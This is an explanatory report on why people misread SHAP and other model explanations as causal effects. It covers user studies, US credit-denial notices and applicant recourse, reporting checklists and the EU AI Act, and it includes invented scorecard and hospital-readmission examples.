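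The interviews show that people make this mistake, but they don't show that the chart changed anyone's beliefs, because there was no comparison group and most people have already heard that weight matters for diabetes. Jin and colleagues recommend that designers warn users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome.

### Data scientists using SHAP

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools and surveyed another 197 people with machine learning experience. Each participant used either SHAP charts or those of a generalized additive model, the type of model that Caruana, one of the researchers, had fitted to the pneumonia data.

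The models used American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists showed any suspicion of the jump. One said that being 38 seemed to have the largest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why and decided that it made sense.

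Few survey respondents knew what the scores meant. For the chart of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described what the score axis represented, and 55% did not understand it at all. For the global importance summary, 1.9% described the axis accurately and 48% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the outcomes in the data.

Some participants explained the scores with stories about the world. One approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. For about half of the survey participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no more likely to voice suspicions, and one wrote that the result "makes actual sense". People with more experience of machine learning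 read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model to use.

The study by Kaur and colleagues shows that expertise gives data scientists little protection against reading attributions causally, since people who do not know what a score represents are unlikely to know its limits. It does not measure how many data scientists make this error, because Kaur and colleagues did not ask participants whether changing a feature would change a person's income.

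A later experiment found that interpretability tools can make practitioners' understanding worse. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a model and its data. Those with access to the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate than those without it. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the tendency of people with limited time and attention to settle for an answer that seems good enough. A causal story about a high score may often seem good enough.

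### Why explanations sound causal

Tešić and Hahn base their own explanation on research into how people judge causes. People can do this by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In one of their examples, a runner with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and she loses the race. People who know of another painkiller without this side effect tend to blame the one she took. They tend to blame it less if the other painkiller also causes fatigue, because she would have been tired either way.

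A counterfactual explanation has the same form. It makes a correct causal claim about the model's output, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom's record had included an office plant. The reader only has to replace "the system would have predicted a higher salary" with "Tom would have earned more" to turn this into a false claim about the world.

This account fits the main result of the salary experiments, where counterfactual explanations raised recommendations without raising people's estimates of how well the factors predict salary. Another experiment also seems to support it but is less informative. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people learn to predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the legal alcohol limit. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit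 if he had had three drinks instead of five. Others read that John was over the limit because he had drunk five, and a third group got no explanation.

The counterfactual group predicted 63.6% of the app's decisions correctly, significantly more than the 59.0% for the group without explanations. The "because" group, at 61.4%, did not differ significantly from either. The counterfactual group also found its explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than the "because" group found theirs. Warren and colleagues think counterfactuals help because they make people consider two possibilities at once. They cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at several pictures when they heard a counterfactual, but at only one when they heard a causal statement.

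But drinking does raise blood alcohol, so a causal reading of the app's explanations was correct, and the experiment could not have detected a mistaken causal reading. It also did not show that a counterfactual conveys a cause better than the word "because" does.

Counterfactual wording cannot be the whole explanation, since people also draw causal conclusions without it. In the second salary experiment, a prediction alone raised recommendations. The bar charts that Jin and colleagues showed participants contained no counterfactuals either. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) found in a study of 200 people that feature importance was easier to understand than counterfactual explanations but misled people more often, and that those it misled were overconfident. This evidence is only indirect, because the study tested unsupported conclusions about models,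 not about causes in the world. Still, if the wording were the main problem, counterfactual explanations would probably have misled more people than feature importance did.

The reader's purpose may matter at least as much. Tom wanted a raise, the participants who misread the diabetes chart mostly wanted to lower their risk, and the researchers asked the credit-card interviewees what the applicant should change. All of them needed to know what effect an action would have, and they looked for the answer in whatever explanation they were given. On this view, people looking for advice already tend to read explanations causally, and counterfactual wording strengthens that tendency. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model relies on a person's sex would then draw fewer causal conclusions from the same chart.

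No published experiment seems to vary the reader's purpose in this way, or to repeat the salary task with SHAP charts alongside counterfactual and "because" explanations. Without such an experiment, the effect size Tešić and Hahn measured is a poor guide to how strongly attributions change causal beliefs.

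## Credit-denial notices and advice on what to change

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must explain why, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. The letter lists reasons such as "length of employment" or "bankruptcy". Lenders that use machine learning often choose these reasons by ranking features with SHAP or LIME, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024).

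An applicant may want to know why the application was rejected, what would get it approved, or what would make default less likely. An attribution can correctly explain the rejection and still mislead the applicant about the other two. The interviews about a credit-card limit suggest that people who need advice will look for it in the denial letter anyway.

### What the law requires

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons for adverse actions such as denying credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules that implement the act, called Regulation B. The CFPB's *Revocations or Unfavorable Changes to the Terms of Existing Credit Arrangements* (2022) quotes the statute's requirement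 that a statement of reasons contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". A lender may instead tell applicants that they have a right to request the reasons.

Regulation B requires the lender to disclose every principal reason for its decision. Neither the Act nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. In practice, lenders list no more than four.

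The official commentary gives two example methods for lenders that score applications. One compares the applicant's points on each feature with the average points of people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses the average for all applicants. In both methods, the lender gives as reasons the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Lenders may use other methods. They need not explain how or why a feature counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough, but the reasons must accurately describe features the lender scored.

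The duty to give reasons is still in force in late 2026, although regulators have withdrawn some of the guidance on it. In one circular, the CFPB had told lenders that use AI not to pick inaccurate reasons from its sample checklist. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, report that the agency withdrew that circular and a related one in 2025, but that the statute and the commentary on reasons did not change. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, provides that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), and did not change the duty to give reasons.

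The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is giving its bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The campaign group Better Markets says the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

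From January 1, 2027, Colorado will go further than federal law by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has also adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services.

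### From points to reasons

An invented scorecard shows how the two methods in the commentary work. The pass mark is 80, and the applicant scores 70.

| Feature | Points | Applicant's value | Applicant's points | Average points, just passed | Average points, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | 2 per year | 3 years | 6 | 18 | 16 |
| Unused share of card limit | 0.4 per percentage point | 40% | 16 | 22 | 28 |
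| Time in current job | 3 per year | 4 years | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Monthly income | 9 per $1,000 | $4,000 | 36 | 27 | 36 |
| Total | | | 70 | 82 | 95 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 12 points behind on the age of her oldest account, 6 on card use and 3 on time in her job, but 9 points ahead on income. Compared with all applicants, she is 12 points behind on card use, 10 on account age and 3 on time in her job, and level on income. The leading reason is her short credit history by the first method and her card use by the second, and both are accurate.

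Because the scorecard only adds up points, these differences are also the features' marginal SHAP attributions. The commentary's methods, which date from 1985, therefore give the same rankings as SHAP does with two different reference groups.

The calculation is harder when features interact. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who work at the bank Wells Fargo, propose a method for models with interactions in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They compare the refused applicant with a single reference profile that the model would approve, and use the Shapley rule to divide the gap in the log odds of default among the features. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

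Nair and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network fitted to simulated data on 50,000 card customers. The network refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 25%. It estimates a 1.6% chance for the reference profile and 29.4% for one refused applicant. After they group overlapping features, the age of the applicant's credit history accounts for 59% of the gap between these estimates and recent credit inquiries for 36%. An inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's credit file, usually because that person has applied for credit.

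This applicant was only 0.22 in log odds from the 25% approval threshold, compared with 3.24 from the reference profile. Before grouping, the three inquiries in the past year contribute about 1.0, or a third of a point each, so one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. A letter based on the attributions would still list the age of the credit history first, because the attributions explain why the applicant looks riskier than a very safe customer.

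Nair and colleagues say their method works with any approved reference, and mention the nearest point on the decision boundary as one option. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the boundary, because the letter should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it.

The leading reason for a denial can change with the choice of reference group, even among people who barely passed. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate an applicant who has a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and uses 53% of the available credit. When the reference is a broad group of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributes most to the gap. For the same applicant and model, credit use contributes most when the reference is those who had more similar payment histories and used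 27% of their credit on average.

### One action, two features

The applicant in the invented example needs 10 more points. Any one of these changes would be enough by itself:

- five more years of credit history
- another 25 percentage points of unused card limit
- three years and four months more in her job
- $1,112 more income a month

Higher income would get her approved, but income is missing from her list of reasons because it did not count against her.

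These are counterfactual explanations, and they can mislead her too. Barocas and colleagues argue that such advice assumes people can act to change each feature without affecting the others. Suppose she takes a new job that pays $1,200 more a month. She gains 10.8 points for income but loses all 12 points for time in her job, so her score falls to 68.8. To pass by changing jobs, she would need a raise of about $2,450 a month.

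Waiting helps more than the list suggests, because each year adds 2 points for account age and 3 for time in her job. She will pass in two years if nothing else changes. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with a diagram of income and length of employment, in which a small raise in the old job leads to approval but a new job with a larger raise does not.

Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera concluded in 2020 that recourse requires a causal model. In their argument, a counterfactual explanation describes a record that the model would approve, but does not describe how to get there. To recommend an action, the adviser needs to know how a change in one feature affects the others. For the scorecard, that knowledge gives a formula for each action:

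- wait t years: score = 70 + 2t + 3t
- take a job that pays r thousand dollars more a month: score = 70 + 9r − 12.

The adviser can then look for the easiest action that brings the score to 80. In real life, the equations are harder to write down. For example, a longer commute might raise her spending, and therefore her card balance. Karimi and colleagues later proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, and proposed choosing actions that work with high probability. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, similarly distinguishes explaining a model, where inputs can vary independently, from explaining a system, where features affect one another.

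Barocas and colleagues identify other hidden assumptions. One is that the training data are enough to put different features on a common scale. The data can show how unusual five extra years of credit history or $1,112 more a month would be, but not which is harder for this applicant to get. Another is that a feature matters only for the decision at hand, although someone who works longer hours to qualify for a loan could lose a place on a course.

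They also question the assumption that the model stays the same over time. If the applicant waits two years and the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 85, she will be refused again. Advice also becomes unreliable if the model is not monotonic, so that a change helps up to a point and then hurts. The same is true if the lender can do more than approve or refuse, for instance by offering a loan at a higher interest rate.

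### How often the listed reasons offer a way to approval

Cheon and colleagues measured how often a letter based on attributions would name at least one feature that the applicant could change to get approved. They call a list with no such feature "reasons without recourse". Their responsiveness score for feature j is

μ(j) = P( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ A(j) ),

where x is the applicant's record and f is the model's decision. A(j) contains every feasible change to feature j, together with unavoidable effects on other features, such as growing older while an account ages. The score is the share of these changes that lead to approval.

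In one of their examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the application with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

Cheon and colleagues used three public lending datasets: one from the credit-scoring company FICO (5,842 people), a German dataset (1,000) and "Give Me Some Credit" from the data-science site Kaggle (120,268), here called Givemecredit. They fitted several kinds of model and listed up to four features for each refused applicant. The table shows percentages of refused applicants.

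| Dataset and model | Could get approved by changing one feature | SHAP lists at least one such feature | LIME lists at least one such feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| FICO, XGBoost | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| German, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Givemecredit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
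| Givemecredit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

The rate of reasons without recourse therefore ran from 43% to 100% for SHAP and from 42% to 100% for LIME.

Some of these failures come from the model, not the attribution method. With XGBoost on the FICO data, three quarters of refused applicants could not get approved by changing any single feature, and 53% could not get approved by any feasible combination of changes. SHAP identified a useful feature for about 70% of those who could get approved with one change. On the German data, where people can change only 9 of the 36 features, it failed to identify one for nearly all such applicants.

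Removing the unchangeable features from the list helps only partly. For logistic regression, this raised the share of SHAP lists with a useful feature from 22.7% to 29.7% on the FICO data and from 0% to 34.9% on the German data. Even if people can change a feature in principle, changing it may not be enough to alter the decision for a particular applicant.

Naming a responsive feature can still be poor advice if the letter doesn't say which way and how far to change it. In a version of the Givemecredit data with finer measurements, an XGBoost model denied an applicant using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved that applicant at 66%, but not at 55%. It would have approved another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, only if that income fell by at least 581. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should prevent such reversals by constraining their models so that, for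 example, a larger overdue amount never lowers the predicted risk.

The study measured how models respond to altered records and did not follow real applicants. The figures for people who could get approved are optimistic because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, so doubling one's income counts as feasible. Their formula also gives easy and hard changes the same weight, although they describe a version that accounts for difficulty.

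### A better score without a better outcome

Responsiveness scores and causal recourse both aim at approval. Whether an action makes default less likely is a separate question, with its own expression:

- approval: is f(x after the action) at or above the pass mark?
- outcome: how much higher is P(repays | do(action)) than P(repays | do(nothing))?

The applicant in the invented example owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit. If she pays off $1,250 from her wages, she uses 35% of the limit and reaches 80 points. She would also reach 80 points if the card company raised her limit to $8,600, or if she paid off the $1,250 with an unreported loan from a relative. In both cases she owes as much as before, so there is little reason to think she would be more likely to repay the new loan. She could also build up emergency savings, which might well prevent a default but would earn no points because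 savings are not on the scorecard.

Barocas and colleagues treat "gaming", or raising a score in a way the lender did not intend, as another result of the gap between features and actions. The lender assumes that people will lower their card use by paying off debt, but the feature records only the percentage of their credit limit in use. Gaming can hurt the applicant as well as the lender, since approval for a loan she cannot repay leaves her with more debt and a damaged credit record.

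In 2023, Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup proposed a form of recourse that uses causal knowledge to recommend only actions that make the good outcome itself likely, in this case repayment. Under ordinary causal recourse, the adviser might instead recommend the higher card limit because it is the easiest way to get approved. König and his colleagues also design the decision rule to stay accurate after people have acted on the advice, so those who improve can expect approval.

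The causal knowledge is hard to get. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in 2020 that designing a scoring rule that encourages real improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. A lender could run an experiment to estimate the effect of paying down cards on default, for example by offering a random group of customers help with a repayment plan. Without an experiment, it would need records of everything that influences both card balances and default, including job insecurity and illness.

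Data on actual defaults do not remove the need for these assumptions. Sudjianto and Burakov study a measure of how much a feature adds to what a lender already knows. In their example, applicants whose records are otherwise identical have a 10% chance of default. For one applicant, the chance rises to 20% once the lender learns about their card use, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. Although the measure concerns real defaults rather than the model's score, Sudjianto and Burakov state that it does not describe the effect of changing the card balance. It is also not a reason for the denial, because it does not explain the gap between the applicant's score and a passing score.

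### Reasons that applicants cannot act on

Lenders can reply that these notices have purposes other than advice. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, shows that the lawmakers of 1976 wanted to educate applicants. But two of the lawmakers' three example reasons for denial were a short residence in the area and a recent change of job, and an applicant can do little about either except wait.

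Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes that a reason for denial can serve even if the applicant cannot change it. The first is to discourage discrimination. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and a lender that refused someone because of age should have to say so. The second is to help applicants find errors. Someone who has never missed a payment and reads "delinquency" in the letter has a good reason to check the credit file. For both purposes, the letter must name the features the model actually used, and attributions can help identify them.

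A letter that listed only responsive features would serve these purposes badly. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 59% of refused applicants would get no reasons, because no single change would get them approved. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whose prediction is fixed and notifying the developers or regulators instead. Current law entitles those people to reasons too, and they may have the most cause to suspect discrimination or a mistake.

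Even if the letter should describe the model, it is still unclear which features it should name. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high card use raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Nair and colleagues' method splits the joint effect equally, giving each feature 2, so a letter with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. If the high card use was recorded by mistake, correcting it would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed feature, but the applicant would have no reason to check it.

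Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose the model applies a penalty if either of two features is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either feature. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a general requirement to be faithful to the model doesn't determine how to rank features, and that a lender has to justify its ranking by the purposes of the denial letter.

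Accurate reasons can also fail to expose discrimination. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. An applicant whose letter correctly lists "length of employment" cannot discover whether the feature stands in for race or sex without data on many other applicants. The CFPB's new rule makes such a discovery less useful under the Act unless there is also evidence that the lender intended to discriminate.

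A lender could send the reasons for its decision and, on a separate page, a few actions it has checked for side effects such as lost job tenure. Barocas and colleagues warn that choosing which options to show gives the lender power over the applicant that it could use in its own interest. For example, a bank might recommend consolidating debts into one of its own loans. Showing every option would reduce that power but could eventually reveal the whole model, and the researchers doubt lenders would agree to that.

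## Reporting rules meant to prevent the error

American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit, but no rule requires anyone to tell readers of a research paper or a hospital dashboard how to interpret a SHAP chart. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions of single predictions, though they say it is not an agreed standard. They argue that an attribution score has no definite meaning until its author states the choices behind it.

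The table applies the checklist to the original drug example, where a dose of 2 gets an attribution of +1 although the drug lowers risk.

| Item | What authors should report | Answer for the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data and the output they explain | Linear model fitted to hospital records; predicted risk score of one patient |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the display treats the scores | Dose, in units above the average; signed scores |
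| R3 | Reference | All patients in the dataset |
| R4 | Value function | Marginal |
| R5 | How the method samples sets of features | No sampling, because there is one feature |
| R6 | Mathematical properties the method has or lacks | All four Shapley properties |
| R7 | Approximation error and random variation | None |
| R8 | Sanity check, such as replacing the model's weights with random ones | Pass: a different slope gives a different score |
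| R9 | One measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability | Resetting the dose to average lowers the output by exactly 1; raising the dose by 0.1 moves the score by 0.05 |
| R10 | Known problems that may apply | Left to the author |

The first nine answers are complete and correct, yet a doctor could still read the +1 as a reason to cut the dose. R8 and R9 test whether a score describes the model, and the +1 does. R1 might help a careful reader, who could work out from "hospital records" that doctors chose the doses. R4 states what the model does with an unknown feature, but Sarpong and Commey call the marginal value function "interventional", a term that readers of Pearl are likely to misunderstand, so an author who copies it may encourage the causal reading.

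Only R10 addresses that reading, and it does so indirectly. Authors are to consult a table of eight problems and report those that plausibly apply. One is causal misinterpretation, for which the table recommends causal Shapley values and a causal graph. That remedy is incomplete because causal Shapley values give breakfast a negative score in the diabetes example.

Sarpong and Commey's own sample answers show how easily an author can overlook the problem. In their R10 entry for a model of credit default, they mention only that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. They do not warn that lowering the ratio might not make default less likely, although lenders and applicants could easily assume it would.

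Elsewhere, they list published claims that attributions do not support. One is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score. That is wrong even as a statement about the model. In the drug example, the score is 1, but another unit of the drug raises the model's output by only 0.5. The checklist does not require authors to check their conclusions for such claims, list unrecorded confounders or rule out particular uses.

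### What established documents require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets a reporting standard for medical papers on predictive models. It replaced a 2015 guideline and covers machine learning as well as regression. Its content was settled at a meeting after two surveys of specialists, the second with 200 participants. The checklist has 27 items with 52 parts. None mentions causal interpretation, SHAP or any other way of explaining a model, although the article lists decisions to start treatment or change a patient's lifestyle among the uses of predictive models.

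Two items are the most useful for preventing a causal misreading. The first requires authors to describe the model's intended purpose and users. The second requires them to give details of any treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, "if relevant". In the pneumonia project, an author following the second item would have had to state that every patient was treated in hospital and that none of the 46 features recorded the treatment. A reader could then have seen that the model did not estimate anyone's risk at home.

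*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) cites TRIPOD+AI item 12e as a requirement for transparent explanation, but that item concerns measures of predictive performance. The paper warns that SHAP scores are not evidence of causal effects, and proposes checking whether the most influential features are consistent with medical knowledge. This check would catch the asthma score, but it would miss a false effect that looks plausible, like that of ad spend in the subscription simulation. It could also reject a feature that predicts well for non-causal reasons.

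In *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025) point out that neither TRIPOD nor STROBE, a guideline for observational studies, recommends specific ways to avoid confusing prediction with causation. They add that neither fully suits a study that aims to find which features predict an outcome. TRIPOD is written for papers that present a model for use, and many of STROBE's items concern confounding. So neither guideline fully suits papers that fit a model mainly to rank its features by SHAP.

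Model cards are short documents that developers publish with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed them in 2019, included a section on intended uses, with a space for out-of-scope uses that they compared to the warning labels on toys. A developer could use that space to warn against choosing a treatment based on the attributions, but would have to think of doing so, because the template does not mention causal interpretation.

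Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems classified as high-risk to give instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where applicable, they must also help the organisation interpret the output. The article does not mention causal effects, but the experiments on lay readers make causal misreading foreseeable, so a provider whose hospital software displays SHAP scores would have good reason to warn about it.

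Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system must provide this explanation and depends on the provider's instructions for the information it needs. As with an American denial letter, a person could receive an accurate explanation and still not know what to change.

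The amended text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones Article 13 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and access to essential services. For AI in regulated products, listed in Annex I, the date is August 2, 2028. Article 86 is not postponed, and the rest of the Act has generally applied since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Article 86 also covers only Annex III systems, so it would not apply to a hospital model that counts as high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

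| Document | Status in December 2026 | Closest requirement | Does it mention causal interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpong and Commey's checklist | Proposal | Known problems that may apply | Yes, in the table behind R10 |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting guideline | Purpose, users and treatments | No |
| Model cards | Voluntary template | Intended and out-of-scope uses | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Not yet applicable | Purpose, foreseeable misuse, help with interpretation | No |
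| AI Act, Article 86 | Not postponed, but reach unclear | Explanation of a decision | No |

### The dispute over causal verbs

Some journals try to prevent causal misreadings by restricting the words authors can use. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, JAMA allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the New England Journal of Medicine does not allow it in observational studies. Editors can apply such rules quickly. The rules also protect readers who would read that a food "reduces" mortality without asking whether the people who eat it differ in other ways from those who don't.

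Supporters of these rules can cite evidence that researchers often overstate their results. The Annenberg School for Communication's release *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026) describes a study led by Calvin Isch and Timothy Dörr, who used language models to analyse almost 200,000 social science articles. They found causal language in 46% of the articles they reviewed, and the distinction between correlation and causation had become substantially less clear over two decades. The release describes the reviewed articles as cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at about the same time and so can seldom show which variable affected which.

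The opposing side wants researchers to state their causal question. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2018 that euphemisms such as "association" hide the aim of estimating a causal effect without making an observational study any better at estimating it. If researchers say they are asking whether a drug lowers mortality, readers can discuss which confounders the analysis needs to adjust for, but if they ask only whether the two are associated, they have no reason to adjust for anything.

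Romo and colleagues found this problem in 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis. The research question was unclear in 17 of them, often because the researchers wrote that they examined "associations". Romo and colleagues recommend asking either what causal effect HIV has on mortality or which conditions predict mortality, and then choosing the analysis to match.

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber et al., 2022) provides the best evidence that cautious words do not work as intended. Haber and colleagues screened 1,170 articles from 18 prominent journals, and three reviewers rated how strongly each eligible article implied causation. "Associate" was the linking word in 45.7% of abstracts, more than any other word. Yet over half of the reviewers thought that "association" implied causation to some degree. In 44.5% of articles, the recommended action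 implied a stronger causal claim than the sentence about the result.

A ban on causal verbs does not cover those recommendations. Of the 30 tuberculosis studies with a predictive question or method, 15 interpreted features as causes, and 14 of those also proposed changing them. Another five proposed changes without interpreting the features as causes, so an editor looking only for causal wording could easily have missed them.

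JAMA is one of the journals that ban causal language in observational studies, but in 2024 it published an article by Issa Dahabreh and its editor-in-chief, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, that proposed allowing causal interpretations of such studies when researchers state the assumptions behind them. Stating assumptions helps readers only if the assumptions are specific. "We assume no unmeasured confounding" is less useful than "we assume that doctors considered nothing except age and kidney function when they chose the dose", because a doctor can dispute the second.

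For attributions, it is more useful to require authors to state whether the model's output or the patient's outcome changes than to ban causal verbs. A ban would forbid some true sentences, such as "Entering a higher dose raises the model's output," which is a correct causal claim in the drug example. It would also allow some misleading ones, such as "Dose is the factor most strongly associated with risk, so hospitals should review high doses," which has no causal verb but gives advice that depends on an effect nobody has estimated. Authors who recommend changing a feature should also have to state the causal question and the assumptions needed to answer it from their data. Most papers that only compute SHAP values could not meet that requirement and would have to drop the recommendation.

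A chatbot's summary may also lose a paper's careful wording. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, language models often make correlational findings sound more causal when users ask them to simplify research or explain its practical implications, as managers and patients are likely to do. With certain prompts, however, the summaries overstated causation less often than the papers' abstracts did.

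### An entry for a hospital-readmission model

An invented example shows what more specific documentation could look like. A hospital predicts which patients will return unexpectedly within 30 days of going home, and one feature it uses is whether staff have ordered home nursing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the chance of an unplanned return under the hospital's usual care. Managers use the total to plan beds, and discharge nurses use individual estimates to decide whose notes to review first. |
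| Data | Routine records from one hospital. Returns to other hospitals are missing. |
| Explanations | SHAP with the marginal value function. The reference is all patients in the training data. Scores are in percentage points of predicted risk. |
| Variables affected by treatment | Home nursing is itself a treatment. Length of stay, number of medicines and the last kidney test partly reflect treatment in hospital. |
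| Unmeasured confounders | Frailty and help from family. Staff consider both when they order home nursing, and both affect the chance of a return. There may be others. |
| Prohibited uses | Do not use the scores to start, refuse or stop home nursing, to tell patients what to change, or to estimate how many returns a programme would prevent. |
| Questions about effects | Contact the research team, which can plan a trial or a study that records frailty. |

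Suppose that 20% of patients are frail. Staff order home nursing for 60% of frail patients and 10% of the others. Home nursing lowers the chance of a return from 40% to 30% for frail patients and from 10% to 8% for the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the other features are unrelated to frailty and home nursing, and that their contributions to the risk are additive.

Among patients with home nursing, 60% are frail, so 21.2% return (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 8%). Among those without it, 10% are frail, so 13% return (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%). The model therefore predicts a risk 8.2 percentage points higher for patients with home nursing, even though sending a nurse to everyone instead of no one would lower the overall return rate by 3.6 points, from 16% to 12.4%. An otherwise average patient with home nursing has a predicted risk of 21.2%, compared with an average prediction of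 14.6%, so home nursing gets a score of +6.6.

A typical caption might read:

> Top drivers of readmission. Home nursing increases this patient's risk by 6.6 percentage points.

A manager who believed it and cancelled all home nursing would raise the rate of returns from 14.6% to 16%, or by about 136 patients for every 10,000 who go home. A corrected caption would be:

> The model's estimate for this patient is above average. It is 6.6 points higher because the record includes home nursing. Staff order home nursing for frailer patients, and the model has no data on frailty. This score does not show whether home nursing helps or harms, so it is not a basis for deciding who gets it.

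The corrected caption keeps the causal word "because" but applies it to the model's estimate. It also gives a specific reason why the score and the effect may differ, unlike the general note about correlation in the salary experiment. The warning appears beside the score because a nurse looking at a dashboard may never open the full entry.

TRIPOD+AI or a model card would prompt a developer to state the purpose, and TRIPOD+AI also covers treatments. Sarpong and Commey's R3 and R4 cover the reference and the value function, and a model card has a place for prohibited uses. None of these documents specifically requires a list of unmeasured confounders. Such a list supports the ban on using the scores to choose treatments. It does not count against the predictions, though it may look like the fault that Ramspek and colleagues criticised in prediction studies.

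The entry cannot provide the missing effect, a reduction of 3.6 points. To estimate it, the hospital would have to record frailty and any other confounders, or randomise home nursing among patients for whom doctors are unsure of the benefit.

### Do such documents change what people do?

Research on reporting guidelines mostly measures whether authors follow them, which is only the first step toward preventing errors. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found studies of predictive models were still incompletely reported years after the first TRIPOD guideline. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (2021) found the same problem in cancer research. These reviews do not prove that the guideline had no effect, because reporting might have been worse without it.

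Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. For one group, the journal required authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist. No manuscript in either group complied fully with the guideline. Reporting improved on only one part of the checklist, the details of how researchers housed and cared for the animals, which rose from 52% to 74% of papers. A ten-item checklist on attributions could similarly produce completed forms and largely unchanged papers. Checking by someone else may work slightly better. When Erik Cobo and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned some papers to an extra review against reporting guidelines, they found at most a small improvement in quality.

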